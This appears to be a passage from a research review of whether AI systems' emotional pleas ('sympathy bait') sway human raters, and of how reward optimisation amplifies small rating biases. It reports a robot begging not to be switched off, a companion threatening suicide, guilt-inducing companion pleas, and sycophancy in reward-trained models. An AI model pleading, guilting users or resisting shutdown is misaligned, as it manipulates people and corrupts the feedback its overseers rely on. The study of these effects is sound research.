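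De Freitas predicts from this that if an experiment made some users more attached to a companion, for instance through personalisation or repeated conversations, pleas should make those users stay longer, but this is still untested. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) analyses a "propensity to engender protectiveness" in detail as one of four potentially harmful traits, but its account of causes and effects is openly speculative.

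If attachment does give pleas their force, pleas from ordinary assistants should have much less force than pleas from companions. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked it below every human relationship listed. An annotator who sees an answer once, from an unnamed model, has even less of a bond with it.

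In interviews, people in long relationships with AI companions do describe something like the missing guilt. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Twelve of the relationships had lasted at least three months, and 13 participants shared extracts from their chats. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. A man who used ChatGPT as a companion mentioned that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once life got better, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Participants said that they felt obliged to care for their companions and that such pleas were effective.

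In one case, the plea backfired. A woman wanted to break up with a Character.AI companion that had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. The threat frightened her, the relationship ended anyway, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had modelled the character on someone from a book who had a mental illness, so this too was partly role-play.

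The interviews make it risky to conclude from Jessie's 15 minutes that machines can't make people feel guilty. But the researchers interviewed sixteen volunteers, whom they found mostly through online communities, so the interviews can't show how common these reactions are. They also can't separate the effect of a plea from the affection the volunteers already felt.

### A robot that asked to stay on

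Experiments with robots provide a cleaner test of whether a plea changes a decision. For *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching…*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Participants planned a week's activities with the robot and played a question-and-answer game with it, while an experimenter in another room secretly chose its responses. A voice over the loudspeakers then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked.

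Nao told about half of the participants "Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared the light would not come back. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 13 to 42 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be zero. People who switched the robot off hesitated for 10 seconds on average if it had objected, compared with just under five if it had stayed silent.

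Some participants gave compassion as their reason, and one said she felt sorry for Nao because of its fear of not waking up. The chatbot experiment lacked such reports of people pitying a machine and acting on it. Other participants mentioned the robot's wishes, their own surprise, curiosity about what it would do next, or worry about pressing the wrong thing. Nao's line combined a fear with a direct request, so the experiment can't show how many people would have responded to the fear alone.

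The robot's friendliness beforehand made no significant difference to how many people left it on. Half of the participants had met a chatty Nao that joked and talked about its birthday, and the rest had met a businesslike one. People hesitated longest, for 14 seconds, when the businesslike robot suddenly pleaded, against six seconds for the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues think the outburst clashed with the impression people had formed. The businesslike robot's plea is also the closest to sympathy bait in an annotation task, where a plea comes at the end of a dry factual answer. But a long pause shows only that the plea got people's attention, and they may have been puzzled rather than sympathetic.

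The option to do nothing probably mattered. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* describes a 2007 experiment by the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck in which a cat-like robot begged for its life while a scientist told participants to turn it off. All of them eventually did. Horstmann and colleagues recount a harsher experiment, modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which participants had to give a robot electric shocks. All of them went up to the maximum voltage, although they showed compassion for the robot.

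In both cases people followed an instruction despite their discomfort. Paid raters also have instructions, so they should be harder to sway than Horstmann's students, except when two answers are nearly tied and being told to pick the better one gives little guidance.

Later researchers have mostly adapted this experiment instead of repeating it. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, studied what people do when a robot asks for one thing and a human has asked for another. According to the summary in Oberlender and Erel (2025), *It was Tragic*, people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely than those with negative attitudes to grant the robot's request not to be turned off. This fits the earlier data, in which the robot's objection made no significant difference to how long people with strongly negative attitudes to robots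 hesitated. If raters vary in the same way, the average effect of a plea will depend partly on which raters a company hires.

Oberlender and Erel's own experiment is a rare case in which people scored the machine itself. Forty students sorted screws while a robotic arm appeared to watch, then switched the arm off. For some, all its motors cut out at once, and most of these students said it had died. For the others, it slowly folded inwards first, and most said it had gone to sleep.

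The arm had behaved identically up to that point, but students who saw it "fall asleep" rated it as more likeable and more intelligent than those who saw it collapse. The sadder ending therefore lowered ratings, whereas sympathy bait would have to raise them. The comparison is loose because the arm never pleaded, and folding up neatly may have looked cleverer than collapsing. Still, the result shows how an emotional impression at the very end can affect a judgment of ability.

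### Raising money for someone else

An AI can also ask for help on another's behalf. This shows whether a machine's appeal can get people to give money, though it isn't sympathy bait, because the emotion concerns a third party. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years. Each of 2,888 people had a text conversation, either with the AI or a canvasser or, in a control group, about an unrelated topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

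The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The AI raised more than the canvassers partly because more people gave (a difference of 6 percentage points) and partly because donors gave larger amounts.

The experiment can't show whether pity or facts produced this result. The researchers told the AI to follow a single strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and didn't test an emotional appeal for comparison. Afterwards, people rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion methods in the questionnaire, including emotional activation. The largest gaps were in helping people plan how they would give (15 points), leading them from small commitments to bigger ones (13) and explaining the impact of a donation (10). The AI may have scored higher on every method just because people who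 felt convinced gave good marks for everything.

The same researchers' experiments on political opinions better support the idea that AI persuades through information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12, and its advantage over specially coached champion debaters disappeared. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

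Opinions and donations may work differently. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on giving. But a rater decides within moments of reading, when any effect should be strongest.

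The political experiments also suggest that a plea may sway people less than confident detail does. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. In the flawed answer about the seasons, the false sentence about July could raise the rating more than the plea at the end.

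## What do the ratings used to train language models reward?

Raters reward many things besides correctness, including a cheerful tone, agreement with the user and tidy formatting. Nobody seems to have measured whether they also reward pleas by the assistant. The closest evidence is mixed. Raters slightly favour answers that show concern for other people's feelings, but they tend to mark down answers that tell personal stories or sound as if a person wrote them.

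Nearly all of this evidence comes from answers that differed in many ways at once. If raters favour cheerful answers, for instance, it may be because those answers were also more accurate. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they record.

### Cheerful answers win more votes

In 2025, Arena published an analysis of how emotional tone affects votes on its site. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned each conversation one of five labels for the chatbot's tone, under instructions to ignore the user's messages and the subject matter.

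| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Very positive | Great enthusiasm, excitement, encouragement |
| Positive | Friendliness, support, slight cheerfulness |
| Neutral | Calm, factual writing with little emotion |
| Negative | Slight dismissiveness, mild criticism, frustration |
| Very negative | Strong dismissiveness, anger, sarcasm |

Answers that were very positive in tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask for abuse with prompts such as "Roast me".

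The scale runs from cheerful to hostile and has no category for sadness, fear or pleading. If an explanation of the seasons ended with "I'm afraid they'll replace me", Gemini would probably label the whole answer neutral because most of it is dry and factual. It might instead label the answer negative, which would group the plea with dismissive and frustrated answers. Either way, the win rates can't show how often answers with pleas win.

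The win rates also don't allow for differences between chatbots. If the strongest chatbots happen to be the most cheerful, cheerful answers will win even if voters don't care about tone. Arena therefore also ran a regression that builds on a method from Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Li and colleagues take the Bradley–Terry formula, with one score for each chatbot, and add a term for each difference in style:

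$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots. Each $z$ measures how much more of some style feature A's answer has than B's, and each $\gamma$ is the weight of that feature in people's votes. A feature that contributes 0.2 helps A as much as a 0.2 lead in strength. For length, $z$ is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 500 gives about 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives about 0.33.

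The regression estimates the strengths and weights together from the votes. This works only because a chatbot's style varies. If every chatbot always kept to one tone, no calculation could separate the effect of its tone on the votes from the effect of its ability.

When Arena controlled for tone, emojis and formatting in its regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Tone therefore seems to affect ratings even after accounting for which chatbot wrote the answer. But the analysis is observational, and Arena warns that answers with a positive tone may also tend to be better. For example, a chatbot might write more cheerfully when a question is easy.

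Cheerfulness is only loosely related to sympathy bait. Arena concludes that voters tend to prefer emotional expression to dry facts, which would favour a plea for sympathy. But answers with a negative tone lost even to neutral ones, so voters may like cheerfulness rather than emotion in general. If so, a worried assistant would do worse than a calm one.

### Raters reward agreement

The classic evidence that raters reward things other than quality comes from research on sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected to make its assistant more helpful. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and then used a regression to predict people's choices from those features.

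The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about the same share as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped.

Those 6 points are a useful comparison for sympathy bait. Agreement appeals to almost everyone who holds an opinion, whereas many people dislike pleas, so a plea probably doesn't have a larger average effect than agreement. The comparison is loose because Sharma and colleagues estimated each feature's effect with the others held constant, and nobody has included pleas in such a regression.

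"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) tested five assistants of the time, all trained with human feedback, and found sycophancy in every one. When users responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Like sympathy bait, such an apology is about the assistant, but it gives in to the user instead of asking for kinder treatment.

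However, models may first become sycophantic before they are trained on ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before any training on preference data, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

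Yang and colleagues found that preference data leaned towards sycophancy. They identified a pattern of activity inside each model that distinguishes agreeing with the user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly different training texts produce it. In all three model families, the chosen answers in the preference data produced it more strongly than the rejected ones. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the most sycophantic datasets were all fine-tuning datasets.

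Human ratings could still have contributed indirectly, because larger models, which had gone through preference training, wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Sympathy bait could spread the same way, so a model that pleads didn't necessarily learn to do so from its own preference data.

### Compassion helps a little, personal stories hurt

Other researchers have measured two features that are closer to sympathy bait. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,394 people from 74 countries talked to 21 language models. At each step, participants scored two to four answers on a 100-point slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers ran the opening answers from 7,960 conversations through Google's Perspective software, which estimates the probability that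 a text has a given attribute.

Perspective defines compassion as concern or support for other people's feelings. A personal story is an experience the writer offers in support of a claim. The table gives the change in score when the probability of an attribute rises by 10 percentage points, with the other attributes held constant.

| Attribute | Published change | Recalculated change |
|---|---|---|
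| Reasoning and nuance | +23.8% | +12.9% |
| Compassion | +1.9% | +1.8% |
| Curiosity about the user or topic | −1.5% | −1.6% |
| Personal story | −4.8% | −6.3% |
| Toxicity | −4.8% | −6.4% |

The recalculated column is needed because Kyrychenko and colleagues divided the effect of moving from 0% to 100% probability by ten. Their regression uses the logarithm of the score, so effects multiply rather than add, and dividing by ten gives the wrong size. Recalculating barely changes the order of the attributes. Reasoning matters most, compassion helps slightly, and a personal story lowers the score about as much as rudeness does.

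The small benefit of compassion is weak evidence about sympathy bait, because compassion is warmth towards someone else. Personal stories are a closer match, since "I tried really hard on this" also describes the writer's own experience. People may have disliked such stories because they were obviously invented, and they might also disbelieve a plea from a machine. However, this analysis counted only stories that supported a claim, which a plea doesn't do. Language models that tell stories about themselves may also be worse in other ways, although the regression partly adjusted for which model wrote each answer.

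The results depend partly on how approval is recorded. Compassion raised scores, but Kyrychenko and colleagues don't report it among the attributes that predicted which answer came top. Most training uses only which answer won. Toxic answers got lower scores on average but were more likely to come top, at least in conversations about controversial subjects. A feature can evidently please some raters very much while putting off most of them, and the same might be true of a plea for sympathy.

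### "Sorry" and the broken heart

Apologies are also similar to sympathy bait. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) collected 120 Reddit posts about problems such as anxiety, parenting and work, and had three language models write a supportive reply to each. A total of 202 raters scored the replies for empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers then tested which common words, phrases and emojis predicted those scores. "Sorry", "really sorry" and a broken-heart emoji all predicted higher scores, and the broken heart was the only emoji with a statistically significant effect.

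These results are less relevant than they seem, because "sorry" in such replies mostly appears in phrases like "I'm sorry to hear that", which express concern for the reader. Raters were also judging empathy, so a reply with bad advice could still score 5 for empathy.

The statistics are also fragile, because the list held about 220 words, phrases and emojis, and around eleven would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. "Sorry" and the broken heart passed only that threshold. "Sorry" was most characteristic of Mistral, which also had the lowest average empathy score, at 3.74 against just over 4 for the other two models. At most, the study suggests that sad language can make a reply seem more caring when the reader is the one in distress.

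### Raters often prefer answers that sound less human

Sympathy bait would be unlikely to earn high ratings if raters disliked everything human-sounding in a machine's answer. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) checked whether they do. To measure how human-like an answer is, they put "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of it and used GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate how probable each combination was. An answer counts as more human-like if it is more probable after "He said" or "She said" than after "It said". "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low.

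In each of five preference datasets, the preferred answers were less human-like on average than the rejected ones. The gap was largest in PRISM, at about 4%. Preferred answers were also less warm and more socially distant. The exception was greetings in PRISM, where preferred replies were about 3% more human-like, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Cheng and colleagues used the same technique to estimate the social status that an answer conveys, which is the closest this research comes to measuring pleading. They compared how well an answer fits after "He commanded", "He proclaimed" or "He demanded" with how well it fits after "He pleaded", "He mentioned" or "He asked". Preferred answers leaned towards the first group, which suggests that a pleading tone might make raters less likely to choose an answer.

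That inference is weak because pleading is only one of three verbs at the low-status end. Low-status answers tend to contain question marks, so the measure may mostly detect requests for clarification. Raters have ordinary reasons to prefer getting an answer over being asked another question.

Differences between models could also explain part of the overall result. The datasets mix strong and weak models, and some of the rejected answers the researchers print are plainly bad. One weak model, asked its age, replied that it was 30. Raters may have rejected that answer because it was wrong, not because it sounded human.

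Cheng and colleagues also ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained a copy of Meta's Llama 3 to write less like a person and had people compare its answers with the original's on 500 prompts. People preferred the less human-like version on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that could easily be chance. Some who preferred the original called it "friendly" or "engaging". One who preferred the less human-like version wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry." If many raters feel that way, an assistant that says it's afraid would probably annoy them more than one that apologizes.

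Personal advice seems to be different. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied answers that protect the user's self-image, for instance by reassuring without criticizing or by accepting a doubtful premise. In reply to open-ended questions about relationships and other personal problems, eight models gave emotional validation in 76% of cases on average, compared with 22% for human respondents. The researchers also found that preference datasets rewarded socially sycophantic answers.

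The two results can both be true, because most prompts in a general dataset aren't about the user's troubles. A user who has just been dumped may want comfort, but one who asks how to configure a server wants instructions. This research looks at comfort given to the user, which is warmth or flattery rather than sympathy bait. The kind of conversation probably also affects how people rate pleas for sympathy, so an average over all prompts could hide an effect that appears only in emotional ones.

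### What preference data can measure

The studies so far tested features that researchers had chosen in advance, and pleas were not among them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a three-step method in which an algorithm finds the features.

1. For each pair of answers, software converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network then learns to describe these differences with 32 features per dataset, of which about four apply to any given pair.
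2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep only descriptions that correctly predict the feature in new pairs.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, allowing for length.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. Many preferences depended on the dataset. In Reddit data, where people vote on comments by other people, offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance raised the win rate by 10 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of ratings of AI answers, practical steps beat advice about mindset by 17 points. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone with jokes and emojis, but PRISM's participants disliked it more than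 any other feature compared across datasets.

This is a reason not to generalise from PRISM, the source of both the finding on personal stories and the largest preference against human-like answers. Voters on Arena might be more tolerant of a plea, or at least more amused by it. The Reddit result also suggests that people may welcome a personal touch from a human author that they would reject from a machine.

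None of the features that Movva and colleagues highlight is a plea by the assistant. This suggests that pleas are rare in these datasets, but it doesn't show how raters would respond to them. The researchers distinguish the preferences that a dataset can be used to measure from those that its raters express, and a dataset without pleas can't be used to measure a preference about pleading. With only 32 features per dataset, the method would also miss a plea that appeared in one answer in a thousand.

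### Tired raters and unsettled preferences

A rater's mood might influence which emotional answers seem good. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under prolonged strain come to favour immediate emotional validation, in which an answer acknowledges distress at once, supports the user unconditionally and waits before giving advice. They reason that distressed people look for comfort and use their own feelings as a guide when judging an answer.

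They report no data from raters. The evidence that annotation can be distressing comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material all day. Some of those workers may also compare chatbot answers, and some comparisons may involve prompts about abuse or self-harm, but public sources don't show how often either happens.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate a possible effect with invented numbers. If strained raters produce a fifth of all labels, and strain raises their preference for validating answers by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for such answers rises by 3 points, however many labels a company collects.

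They make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for unconditional validation should grow with the time they spend on distressing content, which only companies with records of individual raters can check. The other four concern the trained models and are easier for outsiders to test:

- Validating language should be concentrated in answers about trauma and loneliness, not spread evenly over all topics.
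- Models from companies with different rating workforces should differ most on distressing prompts.
- Affected models should spend more of each answer on comfort before turning to advice.
- When a user hints at suicidal thoughts, affected models should offer support more often than a standard refusal.

Confirming these four wouldn't prove that strained raters were responsible, since a company might have wanted a more comforting product. The hypothesis also concerns validation of the user, and it doesn't predict whether a strained rater would sympathize with an assistant that says it's struggling or have no patience left for it.

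Rested raters can be inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of psychology showing that people often have no settled preference until someone asks for one, and then construct it from whatever considerations come to mind. A plea could work this way by bringing its author's fate to mind just as the rater decides.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM where the same person had scored nearly identical material more than once. Out of 683 such pairs, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers treat that as a sign that the person had no real preference about greetings. The scores may instead have varied because PRISM shows several answers together, and a greeting can look better or worse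 depending on the other answers.

In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Among all 100 raters, the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

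The link between high ratings and consistency may be partly an artefact, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models. They found that age, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company couldn't easily use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters when hiring.

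These ratings concern dangerous requests and involve no sympathy for an author. They are relevant because inconsistent raters leaned towards leniency as well as adding random error. If people without a settled view are also the most lenient towards an author who pleads, a company's choice of which raters to keep could change how much pleas affect its data.

### Does any public dataset label pleas?

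LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a public release of about 140,000 votes from 2025. Each entry includes the winner, both conversations in full, counts of length and formatting, and tags for types of request such as mathematics or creative writing. It has no label for tone or pleading. Researchers later used software to label the other datasets for qualities such as compassion or truthfulness, but seemingly none of them labelled pleas for sympathy.

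The conversations in the LMArena release are public, so a researcher could search them for pairs in which exactly one answer contains a plea for sympathy. If a plea raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, the researcher would need roughly 780 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is about one in every 180 votes in the release, and pleas may be far rarer than that in ordinary assistants' answers.

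## How does a small bias in ratings grow during training?

A small bias grows when raters share it and training then optimises strongly for high scores, because training multiplies the odds that the model produces whatever the bias favours. In the worked example below, a plea for sympathy starts in 1% of a model's answers and ends up in 80% of them because it gets a slightly higher reward. If it gets a slightly lower reward, the same process nearly eliminates it.

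The mathematics comes from research on sycophancy, and the experiments are about agreement and formatting. Nobody seems to have tracked the effect of pleas for sympathy during training, so the figures for them are only illustrative.

### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

Suppose raters compare pairs of responses that differ only in that one contains a plea. Some raters misclick or lose concentration, and their mistakes favour the plea as often as they count against it. With 100 comparisons, chance could easily move the plea's share of wins from 50% to 55%. With 10,000 comparisons, the typical error from chance is half a percentage point.

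Now suppose that 10% of raters have a soft spot for pleas, worth a score gap of 2, and the rest are indifferent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group picks the plea 88.1% of the time and everyone else picks it half the time. The plea therefore wins 0.1 × 88.1% + 0.9 × 50%, or about 53.8%, of comparisons. The score gap that best fits this result is

$$\ln\frac{0.538}{0.462} \approx 0.15$$

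Ten times as many labels would give the same 0.15 with a smaller margin of error.

Reward models cope fairly well with random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomising a quarter of the training labels reduced a reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark only from 84.3% to 80.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training formula that corrects for labels flipped at random at a known rate, but this correction would make a shared bias worse. If a developer assumed that 10% of labels were random flips, the formula would adjust the plea's 53.8% to 54.8% and widen the gap from 0.15 to 0.19.

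Checking whether raters agree doesn't help much either, since raters with the same bias agree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters who work under the same conditions may make similar judgments, which leaves a company with less independent evidence than it thinks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much precision as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes a bias harder to measure but doesn't change its average size.

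### How training multiplies a small advantage

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat training as a trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. For each prompt $x$, training looks for the answer probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that maximise

$$\text{average reward} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over the new model's answers, and it measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

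At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. That requires $r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ to be the same for every answer $y$, where $r$ is the reward. Rearranging gives the trained model:

$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

The denominator $Z_x(\beta)$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights answers the model could already give. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by $\Delta$, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^{\beta\Delta}$.

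Suppose pleas appear in 1% of a model's answers (odds of 1 to 99) and carry a reward advantage of 0.2, all else equal. At a pressure of 10, the odds grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and pleas appear in 7% of answers. At a pressure of 30, the factor is $e^6$, or about 403, and pleas appear in 80%. The table also shows results for a disadvantage of 0.2 and for the 0.15 advantage that came from one rater in ten.

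| Optimisation pressure | Disadvantage of 0.2 | Advantage of 0.15 | Advantage of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 4% | 7% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 18% | 36% |
| 30 | 0.002% | 50% | 80% |

So a preference held by a tenth of raters could put pleas in half of all answers.

Researchers use pressures like these, though they usually report the penalty's coefficient, which is 1 divided by the pressure. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used coefficients of 0.1 and 0.01, or pressures of 10 and 100. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.002, a pressure of 500. But a pressure means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the pressure. Real training may also stop well short of the ideal solution. The table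 is therefore a guide to the shape of the growth rather than a forecast.

Training in several rounds can add to the pressure. If each round penalizes distance from the previous round's model, and the rewards stay the same, three rounds at a pressure of 10 have the same ideal result as one round at 30. A penalty that looks strict in any single round can therefore let the model drift far from the original over several rounds.

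### The general condition for growth

The example assumed that answers with and without pleas were otherwise equal. Shapira and colleagues prove a result, their Theorem 1, that doesn't need this assumption. Let $g(x,y)$ be any bounded measure of a behaviour, such as 1 if an answer contains a plea and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z_x(\beta)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)$$

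The left side is the change in how common the behaviour is. The covariance on the right is positive if, among the starting model's answers, those with the behaviour tend to have a higher exponentiated reward $e^{\beta r}$. The equation holds because the trained model's average of $g$ is the starting model's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$ divided by $Z_x(\beta)$, the starting model's average of $e^{\beta r}$. Subtracting the starting model's average of $g$ gives the right side.

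Shapira and colleagues use the theorem to study agreement with users' false beliefs, so applying it to pleas is an inference. The theorem holds for pleas because it covers any bounded, measurable behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether pleas earn more reward than other answers. The size and direction of any growth depend on that difference in reward, which nobody seems to have measured.

When the pressure $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is approximately $1 + \beta r$, so only the average reward matters. Pleas become more common if answers with pleas have a higher average reward than answers without them. In the example, a pressure of 1 would raise pleas from 1% to only 1.2%.

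If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices exactly, this mean gap equals the average log-odds that an answer with a plea beats one without. The average win rate can be misleading, because a few pairs in which the answer with a plea almost always loses affect the average log-odds far more than many pairs in which it wins slightly more than half the time.

For example, suppose nine in ten pleas are mild and beat plain answers 60% of the time, while the other one in ten is heavy-handed and wins only 1% of the time. Overall, pleas win 54% of comparisons. But a mild plea scores 0.4 above a plain answer and a heavy-handed one scores 4.6 below, so pleas score 0.09 lower on average. Very weak training pressure would therefore make pleas slightly rarer.

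Stronger pressure reverses this, because training can drop the blatant pleas and multiply the mild ones. At a pressure of 10, pleas would grow from 1% to about 34% of answers, and nearly all of them would be mild. A company that tested only blatant pleas and found that raters hated them could miss the growth in mild ones.

The opposite reversal is also possible. Shapira and colleagues give a case in which answers with a behaviour earn a higher reward on average, but a few answers without it score extremely well. Weak pressure makes the behaviour more common, while strong pressure favours those few answers and makes it rarer.

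### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-$N$ selection, the model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger $N$ means more optimisation pressure.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this method. Let $U$ be an answer's rank among the starting model's answers, as the share that score no higher. The change in a behaviour is then

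$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

The power $N-1$ gives nearly all the weight to answers near the top of the ranking. Because only rank counts, the size of the plea's advantage may not matter. When answers are otherwise equal, one with a plea always beats those without, whether its advantage is 0.2 or 0.002. If 1% of such answers contain a plea, pleas would appear in 9.6% of the selected answers with 10 candidates and in 63% with 100.

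Other differences between answers weaken the effect considerably. If quality varies independently of pleading and shifts scores by about 1 point (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1), a plea that adds 0.2 points seldom decides which answer scores highest. Answers with pleas would then make up about 1.3% of selected answers when there are 10 candidates and 1.6% when there are 100.

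Best-of-$N$ also limits how far the output can drift. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the standard formula for the output's KL divergence from the starting model, $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, as an upper bound. The bound is 3.6 for 100 candidates, only 2.2 more than for 10.

### What happened with agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement over accuracy, using factual questions from a sycophancy test that draws on collections such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged the model's first answer.

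For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128. On 30–40% of prompts, the supportive answers had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

The researchers then tested whether these gaps predicted behaviour. They split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, and ran best-of-$N$ selection with a different model, a version of Llama 3 that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Selecting from more candidates made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on prompts where correction had. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than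 the original.

The best-of-$N$ result supports the theory because the effect changed direction when the gap did. The 30–40% figure is less certain because the two sets of instructions may have changed the answers' tone as well as their content, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the gap could reflect a preference for encouraging language. On most prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher, so optimising against them would often reduce sycophancy.

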